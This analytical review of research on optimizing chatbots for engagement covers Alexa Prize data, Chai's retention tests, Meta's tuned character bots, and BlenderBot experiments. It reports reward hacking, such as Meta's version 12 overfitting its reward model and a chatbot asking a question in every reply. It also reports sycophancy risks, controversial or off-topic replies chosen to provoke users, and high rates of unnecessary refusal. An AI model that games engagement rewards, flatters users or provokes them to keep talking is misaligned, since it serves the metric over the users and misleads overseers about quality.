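Stanford's bot Chirpy Cardinal finished the 2019 contest with an average rating of 3.6, close to the best. Its median conversation lasted 2 minutes 16 seconds, and the longest tenth lasted almost 13 minutes or more. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) plotted the bot's ratings against the number of turns, the number of different subjects discussed, and the average lengths of the user's and the bot's messages. Ratings rose with the number of turns and subjects at first, but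 eventually fell.

Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the bot ran out of content and callers grew dissatisfied once the experience was no longer new. They contrast their result with the positive correlation that Venkatesh and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, because better bots can keep people talking longer even if the longest conversations with each bot end in boredom.

Sounding Board offers some indirect support for this explanation. It had about 30,000 fun facts and 24,000 amusing thoughts, and its developers updated its content daily. They report that longer conversations tended to get higher ratings, and don't describe ratings falling past a certain length. But the two bots differed in many other ways, so a better test would be to add content to one bot and see whether its ratings then peaked in longer conversations.

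Even if the explanation is right, the fall in ratings doesn't show that callers regretted the whole conversation. Alexa asked for the rating at the end, when any recent repetition would have been fresh in callers' minds. The final ratings from Smith and colleagues' paid judges also followed their opinions of the last few replies most closely. In addition, Alexa's question was about speaking with the bot again, and a caller who has heard everything a bot has to say has little reason to do that, however much they enjoyed the conversation. Modern language models rarely run out of subjects, so this explanation probably matters less for them.

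A bot's limitations can affect how message length relates to ratings. Chirpy Cardinal's ratings rose with the average length of users' messages up to about 12 characters, then declined. The bot often asked questions that called for a short answer and generally had more trouble understanding long replies, so talkative users may have had worse conversations even if their longer messages showed greater interest.

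### How noisy the ratings are

Callers sometimes gave ratings that had little to do with the conversation. Walker and colleagues argue that Athena's conversations of fewer than five exchanges were too short to judge, since greeting callers and asking their names took about four. Most callers gave these conversations a 1, but others rated them highly. The ratings had a variance of 2.51, compared with 1.85 in the data used to train the models. Some low ratings may have come from callers annoyed at starting the bot by accident, and some high ratings from callers being polite.

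Sounding Board also asked some users a few questions about their personality, including about parties and talkativeness. Fang and colleagues found that extraversion correlated with ratings at 0.20 after accounting for conversation length, which was stronger than the correlation of 0.14 between length and ratings. Extraversion was only weakly correlated with length, at 0.08.

In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) had an experimental bot tell a story about a party, with similar questions built into it. Among the 195 users whose answers were clear enough to score, more agreeable people gave higher ratings. Extraverts seemed to as well, but that result could be due to chance. Together the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings. Mood may have a larger effect. The thesis cites another Alexa Prize team, whose callers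 gave ratings 1.4 points higher when they seemed to be in a great mood than when they seemed unhappy.

Noise in the ratings weakens their correlation with conversation length, but it can't fully explain a correlation as low as 0.14. If only a quarter of the variation in ratings reflected what callers thought of the conversation and the rest were random, the correlation without the noise would be 0.14/√0.25 = 0.28, which is still modest. Either the ratings are even noisier than that, or length and enjoyment are only loosely related.

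### Is length more reliable?

Walker and colleagues concluded that conversation length might be a more reliable indicator of quality than ratings. They used PARADISE's regression method to model ratings and length separately. Their best model for ratings explained 13.5% of the variation. For length, they explained 86% with features that any bot could record, such as the share of turns containing compliments, and 97.5% when they added features specific to Athena. Compliments also correlated more strongly with length (0.22) than with ratings (0.07). They argued that length is less subjective because callers are volunteers who keep talking only if they are interested.

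Predictability is weak support for this conclusion, since a measure can be easy to predict without reflecting quality. The 86% may also be too high. Walker and colleagues used proportions instead of counts so that the features wouldn't reveal the conversation's length, but proportions can still reveal it. If compliments make up 2% of a caller's turns, the caller must have taken at least 50 turns, because even one compliment would be a larger share of a shorter conversation. A random forest, which can learn such thresholds, produced the 86%, while linear regression with the same features explained only 18%. Removing features one at a time hardly reduced accuracy in a related model, but that doesn't rule out the problem, because the remaining proportions also contain information about length.

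Predicting a conversation's length from its early exchanges is a fairer test. Using the first ten exchanges, the best model explained 36% of the variation in whether a conversation would reach the median length of 17 exchanges. Using the first 15, it explained 81%, but most of the conversations that fell short of 17 had already ended by then.

Shalyminov and colleagues made a more practical case for using conversation length. Alana generated several possible replies to each message, and a program called a ranker chose among them. The researchers trained one version of the ranker on replies from highly and poorly rated conversations, and another on replies from long and short ones. To compare the two, they took nearly 25,000 replies that users had praised with remarks such as "that's pretty cool", and paired each with a random reply from the rest of the data.

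When each version was trained on 500,000 examples, the one trained on ratings picked the praised reply 84.7% of the time and the one trained on length picked it 82.4% of the time. Fewer than half of the conversations had a rating, so more examples were available for training on length. With up to a million examples, the version trained on length reached 87%.

However, this test may favour length. The number of turns containing praise correlated with conversation length at 0.67, so many of the praised replies probably came from long conversations, and a ranker that had learned what long conversations look like would tend to choose them. The number of turns with negative feedback also correlated with length, at 0.49. Shalyminov and colleagues compared the versions on logged replies, so the results don't show which one would have kept callers talking longer or earned better ratings.

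### What random assignment leaves open

Amazon chose which bot each user talked to, so a large difference in average rating or conversation length between two bots is good evidence that the bots caused it. The correlation between length and rating is harder to interpret because users chose how long to talk. Good replies may lead to both longer conversations and higher ratings, cheerful people may both talk more and rate more generously, or a longer conversation may itself change someone's opinion of the bot.

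These explanations are hard to separate in Papangelis and colleagues' data. Their bot offered its story to 760 users. The 70% who accepted gave an average rating of 3.63 and had conversations of 28.1 turns, compared with 3.00 and 16.5 turns for those who declined. The story itself took 11 turns, which accounts for almost all of the difference in length. The story may have made the conversation more enjoyable, or the people who agreed to hear it may have been easier to please. Those who accepted were also more likely to leave a rating (44% against 32%). Separating the story's effect from the differences between the two groups would require offering it to a random half of users.

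The Stanford team divided Chirpy Cardinal's users among three policies for discussing opinions. The bot either agreed with everything, listened to the user's reasons before disagreeing, or disagreed at first and then let the user persuade it. Paranjape and colleagues report that 59% of users wanted to continue sharing opinions under each of the first two policies, compared with 53% under the third. Comparing users' final ratings would show whether the policies that kept people talking also made them more eager to speak with the bot again.

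## Live A/B tests of chatbots tuned for engagement

The Alexa Prize data don't show what happens to other measures when a developer deliberately raises one. A company with its own app can find out by training a chatbot to raise that measure and running an A/B test. Chai Research and Meta have both published such tests, and both profit from the engagement they set out to raise. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and on its blog it calls thirty-day retention its "north star metric". Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it gains when people use its apps more. Neither company reports whether users' actual ratings rose along with engagement.

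### Chai's labels and best-of-four selection

The 2023 study by Irvine and colleagues used technology that is now old. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that they trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made its replies bland. To choose among its replies, they trained reward models based on GPT-2, an even smaller language model, using labels from the app's logs.

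Chai's continuation label worked best when it required two further messages from the user. A second label, no-retry, marks a reply as good unless the user asks for a new version. A combined label marks a reply as good only if it passes both tests. These labels are far more common than ratings. Of the 70 million replies Chai served each day, users retried about 20% and rated about 1%. Since the app requests ratings for 5% of replies, users apparently ignored about four in five requests.

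The app then used best-of-N selection, with GPT-J generating four replies to each message. Generating eight made conversations a further 6.9% longer, and generating sixteen made them 13.6% longer.

Extra drafts cost more to generate and can make users wait longer. Irvine and colleagues stayed with four drafts. When they delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. A chatbot that writes better replies more slowly could therefore score worse on conversation length.

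### Length against retention

Most of Chai's tests ran for about 12 hours and measured only conversation length. The company then tested the more promising reward models for 30 days on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. One of these longer tests compared three reward models with a version that had none.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Thirty-day retention |
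|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Conversation length and retention rank the three models differently. The model rewarded for continuation lengthened conversations most but brought back the fewest extra users. A developer who looked only at length would have chosen that model and given up more than half of the retention gain from the combined label.

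If the margins are standard errors, the retention gap between the continuation and no-retry models is about two standard errors, so it is unlikely, but possible, that the gap is due to chance. The gap between the no-retry and combined models is small enough to be due to chance.

The retry rate fell by about 8% with all three models, so the no-retry model didn't bring people back by reducing retries more than the others did. One possible explanation, based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, is that rewarding continuation favours replies that are hard to leave unanswered. Such replies lengthen a session without giving the user more reason to open the app the next day. Irvine and colleagues didn't compare the kinds of reply each model chose, so this explanation can't be tested with their data.

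The no-retry model may also have kept more light users, which would have raised retention while holding down the average length, even if nobody talked less. The depth metric in the earlier example can fall for the same reason.

Irvine and colleagues say in their abstract that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length translates into an increase of more than 30% in retention, but the two figures come from different tests. The model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by 16.8% in the same test, and the model that lengthened conversations more did worse on retention.

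The effects on length were also much larger in the 12-hour tests. Rewarding continuation increased conversation length by 50.9% and rewarding no retry increased it by 20.6%, compared with 23.6% and 3.6% over thirty days. The short tests used a larger reward model, but Irvine and colleagues estimate that this should add only about four percentage points. The short tests also included existing users, while the long test followed new ones, so the difference doesn't prove that the effect wore off.

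### What the star ratings added

Chai also trained three reward models on users' star ratings. Selecting for replies likely to get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and selecting for at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Selecting for four stars lengthened them by 1.24%, which is within the 2.47-point margin of error.

A shortage of low ratings is unlikely to explain this result. Although 84.3% of ratings were four stars, the four-star label provided more bad examples for training than the other two labels. About 16% of ratings fell below four stars, while only 1.6% fell below two. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding excellent ones. The choice between three and four stars may also depend more on the user's generosity than on the reply.

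These tests measured conversation length, so they don't show whether selecting for high ratings would have brought more users back. Using the no-retry label, another sign of user satisfaction with a reply, had little effect on conversation length but improved retention much more. A thirty-day test of the ratings models might have shown the same pattern.

### Conversations too long to average

Chai recorded 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. If every user had the same constant chance of continuing, and the median was ten messages, almost no conversations would pass 500. Users evidently range from people who leave after a greeting to people who continue the same conversation for hundreds or thousands of messages.

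The longest 1.2% of conversations dominate the mean, adding at least 0.011 × 500 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 10.5 messages to it, which is more than the length of the median conversation. In a test group of 20,000 conversations, about 20 would have more than 5,000 messages. Chance could easily raise that to 24, and the four extra conversations would add at least one message to the group's mean. A difference of that size between two versions of the chatbot could therefore be due to chance.

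Irvine and colleagues describe the tail as a power law with a slope of −1.8. If that slope describes the probabilities themselves, the chance that a conversation has exactly n messages is proportional to n^(−1.8), and the mean is proportional to

Σ n × n^(−1.8) = Σ n^(−0.8)

This sum grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. A power law has a finite mean only if its slope is steeper than −2, and a finite variance only if it is steeper than −3. Irvine and colleagues mention only the variance, and write that an undefined variance stops the sample mean from converging. But the sample mean would still converge, though slowly, if the true mean were finite. Because the true mean is infinite, the sample mean would tend to keep rising as Chai collected more conversations.

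The shares of very long conversations are too imprecise to show which case applies. The share of conversations longer than a given length falls by a factor of 12 between 500 and 5,000 messages, which implies a slope of about −2.1. But the 0.1% figure is rounded, so any slope from about −1.9 to −2.4 would fit. Real conversations can't be infinitely long, but in either case the mean is too unstable for comparing versions reliably.

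Chai made the mean much more stable by averaging only conversations of at most 100 messages, but dropping longer conversations can reverse a result. Suppose three conversations have 10, 20 and 90 messages, for a mean of 40, and a new version of the chatbot extends the last one to 120. Chai's method drops that conversation, so the mean falls to 15. Counting it as 100 messages would limit the effect of extreme values just as well, and the mean would rise to about 43.

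The cut also removes the heaviest users' longest conversations from the measure. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot encourages excessive use would need to look at those conversations separately.

### Breadth and depth at Meta

Meta's chatbots play characters that users create. Nie and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model, and developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward model for reinforcement learning predicted which of two replies judges would find more engaging, and one-week A/B tests measured whether users' engagement rose.

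The tests reported two metrics, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which users were active, and depth is the average amount of engagement per active user. Meta doesn't specify how it measures engagement for depth, but mentions total messages sent, so depth is probably close to messages per active user. The breadth comparison includes everyone in the two randomly assigned groups, while the depth comparison leaves out inactive users. Because the chatbot can affect who is active, the remaining users in each group may differ in more than the version they used.

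The table shows the lifts, with approximate 95% margins, for the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024, each compared with the version then in use. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, first on prompts from the public and then on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) | Reward model's win rate, public (%) | Reward model's win rate, internal (%) |
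|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (±1.3) | +3.5 (±4.4) | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | +1.7 (±1.0) | +1.4 (±4.5) | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.1 (±1.2) | +3.8 (±3.5) | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.5 (±1.0) | +18.2 (±2.5) | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05 (±0.4) | −2.9 (±2.7) | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 (±0.6) | +19.4 (±2.3) | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 (±2.4) | +11.2 (±3.9) | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.4 (±0.5) | +5.0 (±1.0) | 55.7 | 50.3 |

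Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both metrics, but their figures show a slight fall in breadth for version 8. Five versions had gains in breadth that chance is unlikely to explain, and five had such gains in depth. The largest gains are much larger than their margins of error, so Meta clearly made people use its chatbots more, at least for a week.

Engagement also rose for reasons other than better conversation. Version 9 could generate pictures on request, and Meta attributes a 1.7% lift in breadth to that feature, about the same as the version's whole gain. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked. Meta also reports that unnecessary refusals fell from 48.8% of replies to public prompts in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Users may well talk longer to a chatbot that refuses fewer harmless requests, even if they find its other replies no more engaging.

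### When the reward model was wrong

Version 12 had the highest reward-model score on public prompts, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies that the reward model scored too highly, the extremal form of Goodhart's law described earlier. The low win rate on internal prompts, 43.7%, was a warning that the improvement didn't extend beyond the kind of conversations used in training.

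The failure shows that predicted engagingness and actual engagement can move in opposite directions. The reward model may have misjudged what human judges would prefer, or the judges may have preferred replies that users didn't find more engaging. Meta reports direct human comparisons only up to version 7, so the published results don't show which happened.

Nie and colleagues also describe a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but their detailed results show emojis in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' replies, down from 20.2% in version 10. The chatbot may have put more emojis into each reply, which these percentages wouldn't capture. Even so, the published figures don't establish that emojis caused the drop in engagement.

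After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The results give little support for this exact limit. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public prompts and the largest gain in breadth, while version 11 had 66.5% and one of the largest gains in depth. Across the eight versions, the correlation between win rate and depth lift is about 0.1 for public prompts and 0.5 for internal ones. Eight versions are too few to estimate either correlation well, but a large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign than a high win rate alone.

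Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on judgements up to September 2024 picked the judges' preferred reply 72.5% of the time in a batch from that month, but only 55.8% in a batch from November. Guessing would give 50%. Meta therefore kept adding new judgements. It also took training prompts from conversations with the latest version of the chatbot. In an A/B test, these prompts raised depth by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions.

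Other safeguards targeted superficial style. Meta removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would have fewer chances to learn those differences. Even when Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model in one experiment, the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta then began cleaning up the training prompts as well.

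### Why Meta didn't train directly on thumbs-ups

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would answer it or give it a thumbs-up. These two predictors ranked the versions in broadly the same order as the main reward model. Their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently did not clearly indicate that version 12 would fail.

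Nie and colleagues decided against using the predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them, flattering them or wishing them good night. A model trained on those reactions may learn to flatter users, a risk that Nie and colleagues connect to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Delayed feedback causes a different error. If the chatbot asks a useful question and then gives a good answer, the user may rate only the answer. The predictor then learns to score long answers higher than clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer possible. Users' moods also carry over from one reply to the next, so a predictor may give a weak reply a high score when the earlier conversation went well.

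Nie and colleagues also report that the ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses. As an invented example, if users gave thumbs-ups to 10% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies in image generation, a predictor could do fairly well by recognising romance, without learning what makes a reply good. If Meta then trained the chatbot to raise the predictor's score, the chatbot might learn to turn other conversations romantic.

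Meta instead used the thumbs-up and continuation predictors as extra scores when choosing which existing replies to train on. This optimizes for the scores less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because it selects from replies the chatbot already writes. Reinforcement learning can keep changing the chatbot until it produces replies that score well because of a predictor's errors. Chai's best-of-four selection was also weak optimization, as is the reranking of BlenderBot's replies covered in the next section.

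*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, found that a model that correctly predicts users' behaviour in logs may still not predict which chatbot will engage people more. Li, Nath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user of a general assistant would start a new session within six hours. They used it to score candidate versions of the assistant before A/B tests began, then compared its predictions with the test results after seven days.

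When the two versions differed in model capability level, 53 of the classifier's 54 confident predictions across two sets of tests were in the wrong direction. It made no such errors between versions at the same level. One possible reason for the errors is that people also return quickly when an answer was no use to them, a problem with the label that Li and colleagues acknowledge. They largely corrected the errors with a formula that combined the classifier's score with other information, including each version's capability level. The formula made no wrong-direction predictions in either set, but its advantage over the raw score was uncertain for versions at the same level.

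### Instructions, mathematics and code

Nie and colleagues argue that engagement and instruction-following needn't conflict. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The table compares three versions with Meta's baseline Llama model.

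| Test | Llama baseline | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5% | 59.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5% | 63.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (coding) | 86.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

The gain on IFEval was mostly a recovery, since even version 14 scored slightly below the baseline. Most of it came before the public launch, while the largest engagement gains came later. Meta's judges had marked replies that broke a character's instructions and rewritten some of them, so the chatbot was trained directly to follow instructions. The results show that Meta could improve engagement and instruction-following in one project, but not that training for engagement alone would have improved instruction-following.

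Version 7 scored below the baseline on all five tests, with the largest drops on MATH (17.5 points) and MBPP (19.4). Training for engagement may have contributed, but it is a poor explanation for the whole loss because version 2 had already scored far lower on MATH, and the score then rose along with engagement for most of the project. The MBPP score, by contrast, reached 70.0% in version 8 and fell to 55.8% by version 14.

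Meta changed several things at once. It trained the chatbot on social conversations, safety examples and image requests, and the chatbot's replies averaged about 40 to 70 tokens (words or parts of words). Replying briefly could hurt performance on problems that require several steps. To measure how much of the performance loss came from engagement tuning, Meta would need to train a second chatbot on similar data without rewarding engaging replies.

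These tests also leave out much of what matters in a companion chatbot. Meta tracked safety violations, preachiness and positive sentiment, but didn't report whether users became more dependent on the chatbot or whether it agreed with them when it shouldn't have. The positive-sentiment score rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, which could mean the replies became kinder or more flattering.

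### What one-week tests miss

People may use a new feature more at first because it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) calls this the novelty effect and describes how it fades. Meta's one-week tests can't show how much of an 18% or 19% rise in depth lasted. Unrequested pictures seem especially likely to lose some of their appeal as users get used to them.

Effects on retention can also take longer than a week to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only 15% of it is visible after seven days.

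Chai's data show a similar delay. The retention gain for each reward model grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. If the gain starts from zero on day 1, a model that raises retention by 30% on day 30 raises it by only about 17% on day 7. Irvine and colleagues infer that retention decays exponentially, but this pattern fits a power law better. If retention on day t is proportional to t^(−a), slightly reducing the exponent a produces a gain that grows roughly with the logarithm of t.

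Even so, short tests usually get the direction right. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that reversals are rare. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Netflix researchers compared conclusions from 14 days of data with conclusions from 63 days and found that about 95% agreed. This agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched 79% of the 63-day results. The 14-day method found 65% of the changes that proved beneficial after 63 days, but it never recommended one that proved harmful. Li and colleagues likewise found no reversals in tests of Meta's assistant among effects that were significant after both three and seven days.

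The exceptions matter for chatbots because they often involve the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that weakened the penalties on clickbait and other poor content for some users. After a month, those users were more active than others on most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse when it showed fewer sensational videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

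A search engine that returns poor results resembles a chatbot that needs several attempts to understand a question. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that made Bing's results very poor, after which distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%. In a separate experiment cited by Sigerson and colleagues, Bing deliberately showed less relevant results. Users again worked harder to refine their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Researchers who measure a chatbot's conversation length for one week could mistake such extra effort for greater interest.

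Adding up the gains from repeated short tests can also overstate how much a chatbot has improved. Suppose a company tests three new versions in each round, none better than the current one, and each measured lift has an independent error of two percentage points. If the company adopts the best-looking version whenever its lift is positive, the recorded gain averages about 1.8% per round. After eight rounds, the company would record a total gain of about 15% even though the chatbot had not improved.

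Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, corrected for this when they tuned Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They changed its instructions through eight rounds of 48-hour tests. In each round, they excluded any version that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, then chose the one with the highest next-day retention. Multiplying the measured gains gave a total gain of 29.4%, which the correction reduced to 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds produced clear evidence of an improvement on their own.

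Multiplying Meta's eight depth lifts gives a total lift of 74%. Picking updates that did well partly by luck probably inflates this total less than it did for Ash, because Meta's largest lifts are many times their margins of error. The total could still be too high if some of the lifts faded as the novelty wore off. Meta's chart of cumulative engagement doesn't show whether this happened, since Nie and colleagues say that model updates don't account for all the growth. Meta could measure the lasting effect by keeping a small random group of users on version 8 for several months and comparing their use, ratings and return visits with those of people who received every update.

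## Training experiments that reward continued conversation

Chai's live tests showed that choosing the replies predicted to keep users talking makes conversations longer, but they did not show what those replies were like. An experiment with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot compared its replies in detail but did not measure whether they kept people talking.

### Choosing among 20 responses

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, started with 3.1 million responses that BlenderBot gave members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They labelled each response good or bad according to what the user did next. Under the simplest label, a response is good if the user replied to it. Another label requires the reply to have at least 20 words. Two others require a reply of at least five words that a separate program classifies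 as positive for one label and joyful for the other.

In Ana's conversation, the first five responses count as good under the reply label. Only the first and third count as good under the 20-word label, because she answered them with 24 and 38 words.

Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict each label from the conversation so far and the response. The system then sent whichever of 20 BlenderBot drafts had the highest predicted score, a method called best-of-N selection.

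The classifiers predicted whether users replied with 68% accuracy and 20-word messages with 76% accuracy, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send, but gave up when accuracy stayed below 60%. Every label they used therefore concerns only the next message, so the experiment tests the effect of rewarding one more reply rather than a long conversation.

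Five crowdworkers compared each chosen response with an ordinary BlenderBot response. GPT-3.5 then checked every system's responses for particular behaviours. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new system won minus the percentage it lost. The second row is a control that picks the response to which BlenderBot assigns the highest probability.

| What the system selects for | Lead over baseline (points) | Seeks information (%) | Off-topic (%) | Insincere (%) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
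|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | – | 32.5 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Most probable response | +3.0 | 43.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| User replies | −1.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Next message has 5+ words | +5.0 | 56.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Next message has 20+ words | +12.0 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Not negative, 5+ words | +8.5 | 60.0 | 14.5 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
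| Positive, 5+ words | +6.5 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Joyful, 5+ words | +9.5 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Selecting for replies produced the most controversial responses, and judges liked them no better than the baseline's. Pang and colleagues suggest that such responses may provoke the user into replying again. Selecting for long messages gave the largest lead over the baseline with judges, yet it produced as many unfriendly responses as selecting for replies did. The instructions defined a good response as sensible, engaging and friendly, so unfriendliness should have counted against this system. But only one in eight of its responses was unfriendly, so it could still win most comparisons.

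### Which differences could be chance

The appendix gives 200 examples per system, which means 34 controversial responses from the baseline and 49 from the system that selected for replies. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 15.4. If both systems produced controversial responses at the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence for a difference in unfriendliness is weaker, with 18 unfriendly responses from the baseline and 25 from the other system, and a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 9.6 points.

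These calculations treat the two sets of responses as independent. If both systems answered the same 200 messages, a message-by-message comparison might be more precise, but it would require the individual results. However, the table contains 35 comparisons with the baseline for particular behaviours, and one or two of them would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

The evidence for a difference between the reply and joy labels is much stronger. Selecting for replies produced 49 controversial responses and selecting for joy produced 17, a gap of more than four standard errors. The joy system also produced clearly fewer than the baseline. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the choice of signal affects how controversial a chatbot is, but only suggestive evidence that rewarding replies makes it more controversial than the baseline.

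Pang and colleagues conclude more broadly that signals based on length tend to increase controversial or unfriendly messages. Most of the support for this comes from the reply label. Selecting for 20-word messages did not change the share of controversial messages, and selecting for five-word messages hardly changed the share of either kind.

GPT-3.5's judgements add some uncertainty. They matched the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time, but even a few errors matter when a behaviour is rare. If GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 5% of friendly responses as unfriendly, about nine of the baseline's 18 "unfriendly" responses would actually be friendly. Random errors usually make systems look more alike than they are, whereas a tendency to mistake cheerfulness for friendliness would make them look more different.

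The judges' preferences are also less certain than they appear in the table. Pang and colleagues collected 100 comparisons per system and added another 100 only for those that were doing well or selected for mood, which slightly favours systems that did well early by chance. Their reported significance levels fit a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives p-values of about 0.05 for long messages and 0.1 for joy. The leads are also smaller against the control that picked the most probable response, falling from 12 points to 7.5 for long messages and from 9.5 to 4 for joy.

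### More questions

A clearer side effect is that every system sought information more often than the baseline. Part of the increase comes simply from picking among 20 drafts, since the control's share also rose, to 43%. But selecting for messages that weren't negative raised the share to 60%. The share of responses that were both off-topic and seeking information rose from 3% to 8% under three of the labels, including joy. Pang and colleagues think the chatbot may ask slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged. See and colleagues' results on constant questions suggest that this habit could help a chatbot in comparisons of single replies but become tiresome over a whole conversation.

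The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a much newer model. Its developers trained the model on tasks in which a simulated user withheld details and the model had to ask for them. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added one penalty for needless content, such as follow-up questions, and another for asking for clarification instead of answering. Unnecessary questions became less frequent. The developers set the weight of each penalty by checking how often it agreed with human labels.

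### What selecting for joy leaves out

Pang and colleagues conclude that developers can learn from users' behaviour without making a chatbot more hostile if they choose the right signal. Selecting for positive or joyful messages reduced controversial responses, and judges still preferred the results to the baseline, though the lead was uncertain. When the researchers excluded the joy system's off-topic, insincere, controversial and unfriendly responses, its lead grew from 9.5 to 16.8 points. By their description, they filtered only the joy system's responses, so some of that growth was to be expected.

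They also warn that fewer controversial messages may mean less discussion of serious matters, such as social injustice or a bad day. GPT-3.5 checked whether a response contained anything controversial, so it might well have flagged a thoughtful reply about abortion law. A chatbot that learned to seek joy might steer someone away from talking about a bereavement. The joy system did not become more sincere either. Its share of insincere responses was 22.5%, compared with 20% for the baseline, a difference well within chance.

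Nobody tested these systems with users, so it is unknown whether controversial responses would draw more replies. A live test could compare controversial and joyful responses on reply rate, return visits and ratings.

### Laughter, sentiment and length

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tested their trained chatbots with people in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 pairs of messages and responses from conversations with more than 40 small chatbots, then used this data to train chatbots with reinforcement learning. The rewards included positive sentiment from the user, laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), the number of words the user wrote, and conversation length.

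Without a constraint, training went badly wrong. One of the rewards was for asking questions, and the chatbot learned to ask one in every response and to make each response as long as the system allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the chatbot for

expected reward / c − KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new chatbot's word choices have moved from the original's. The constant c sets how much reward it takes to justify moving further. With this penalty, the chatbot kept to plausible English and became more polite and cheerful.

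Crowdworkers talked to versions of a chatbot, each trained on a single reward, and rated them on five qualities, including fluency and empathy, using seven-point scales. Out of a possible 35, the version trained on sentiment scored 15.4, the one trained on conversation length 13.6, and the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes 13.0. Most scores have a margin of error of nearly two points, so the gap between sentiment and length could be chance.

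The length reward was also an odd one. In a conversation of N messages, the reward for message n was

γ^(N − n) × N

If the discount factor γ was 0.5, as elsewhere in the training, the ninth message of a ten-message conversation earned 5, the eighth 2.5 and the first 0.02, so most of the credit went to what the chatbot said shortly before the user left. A poor result for this reward is therefore weak evidence against other ways of rewarding length.

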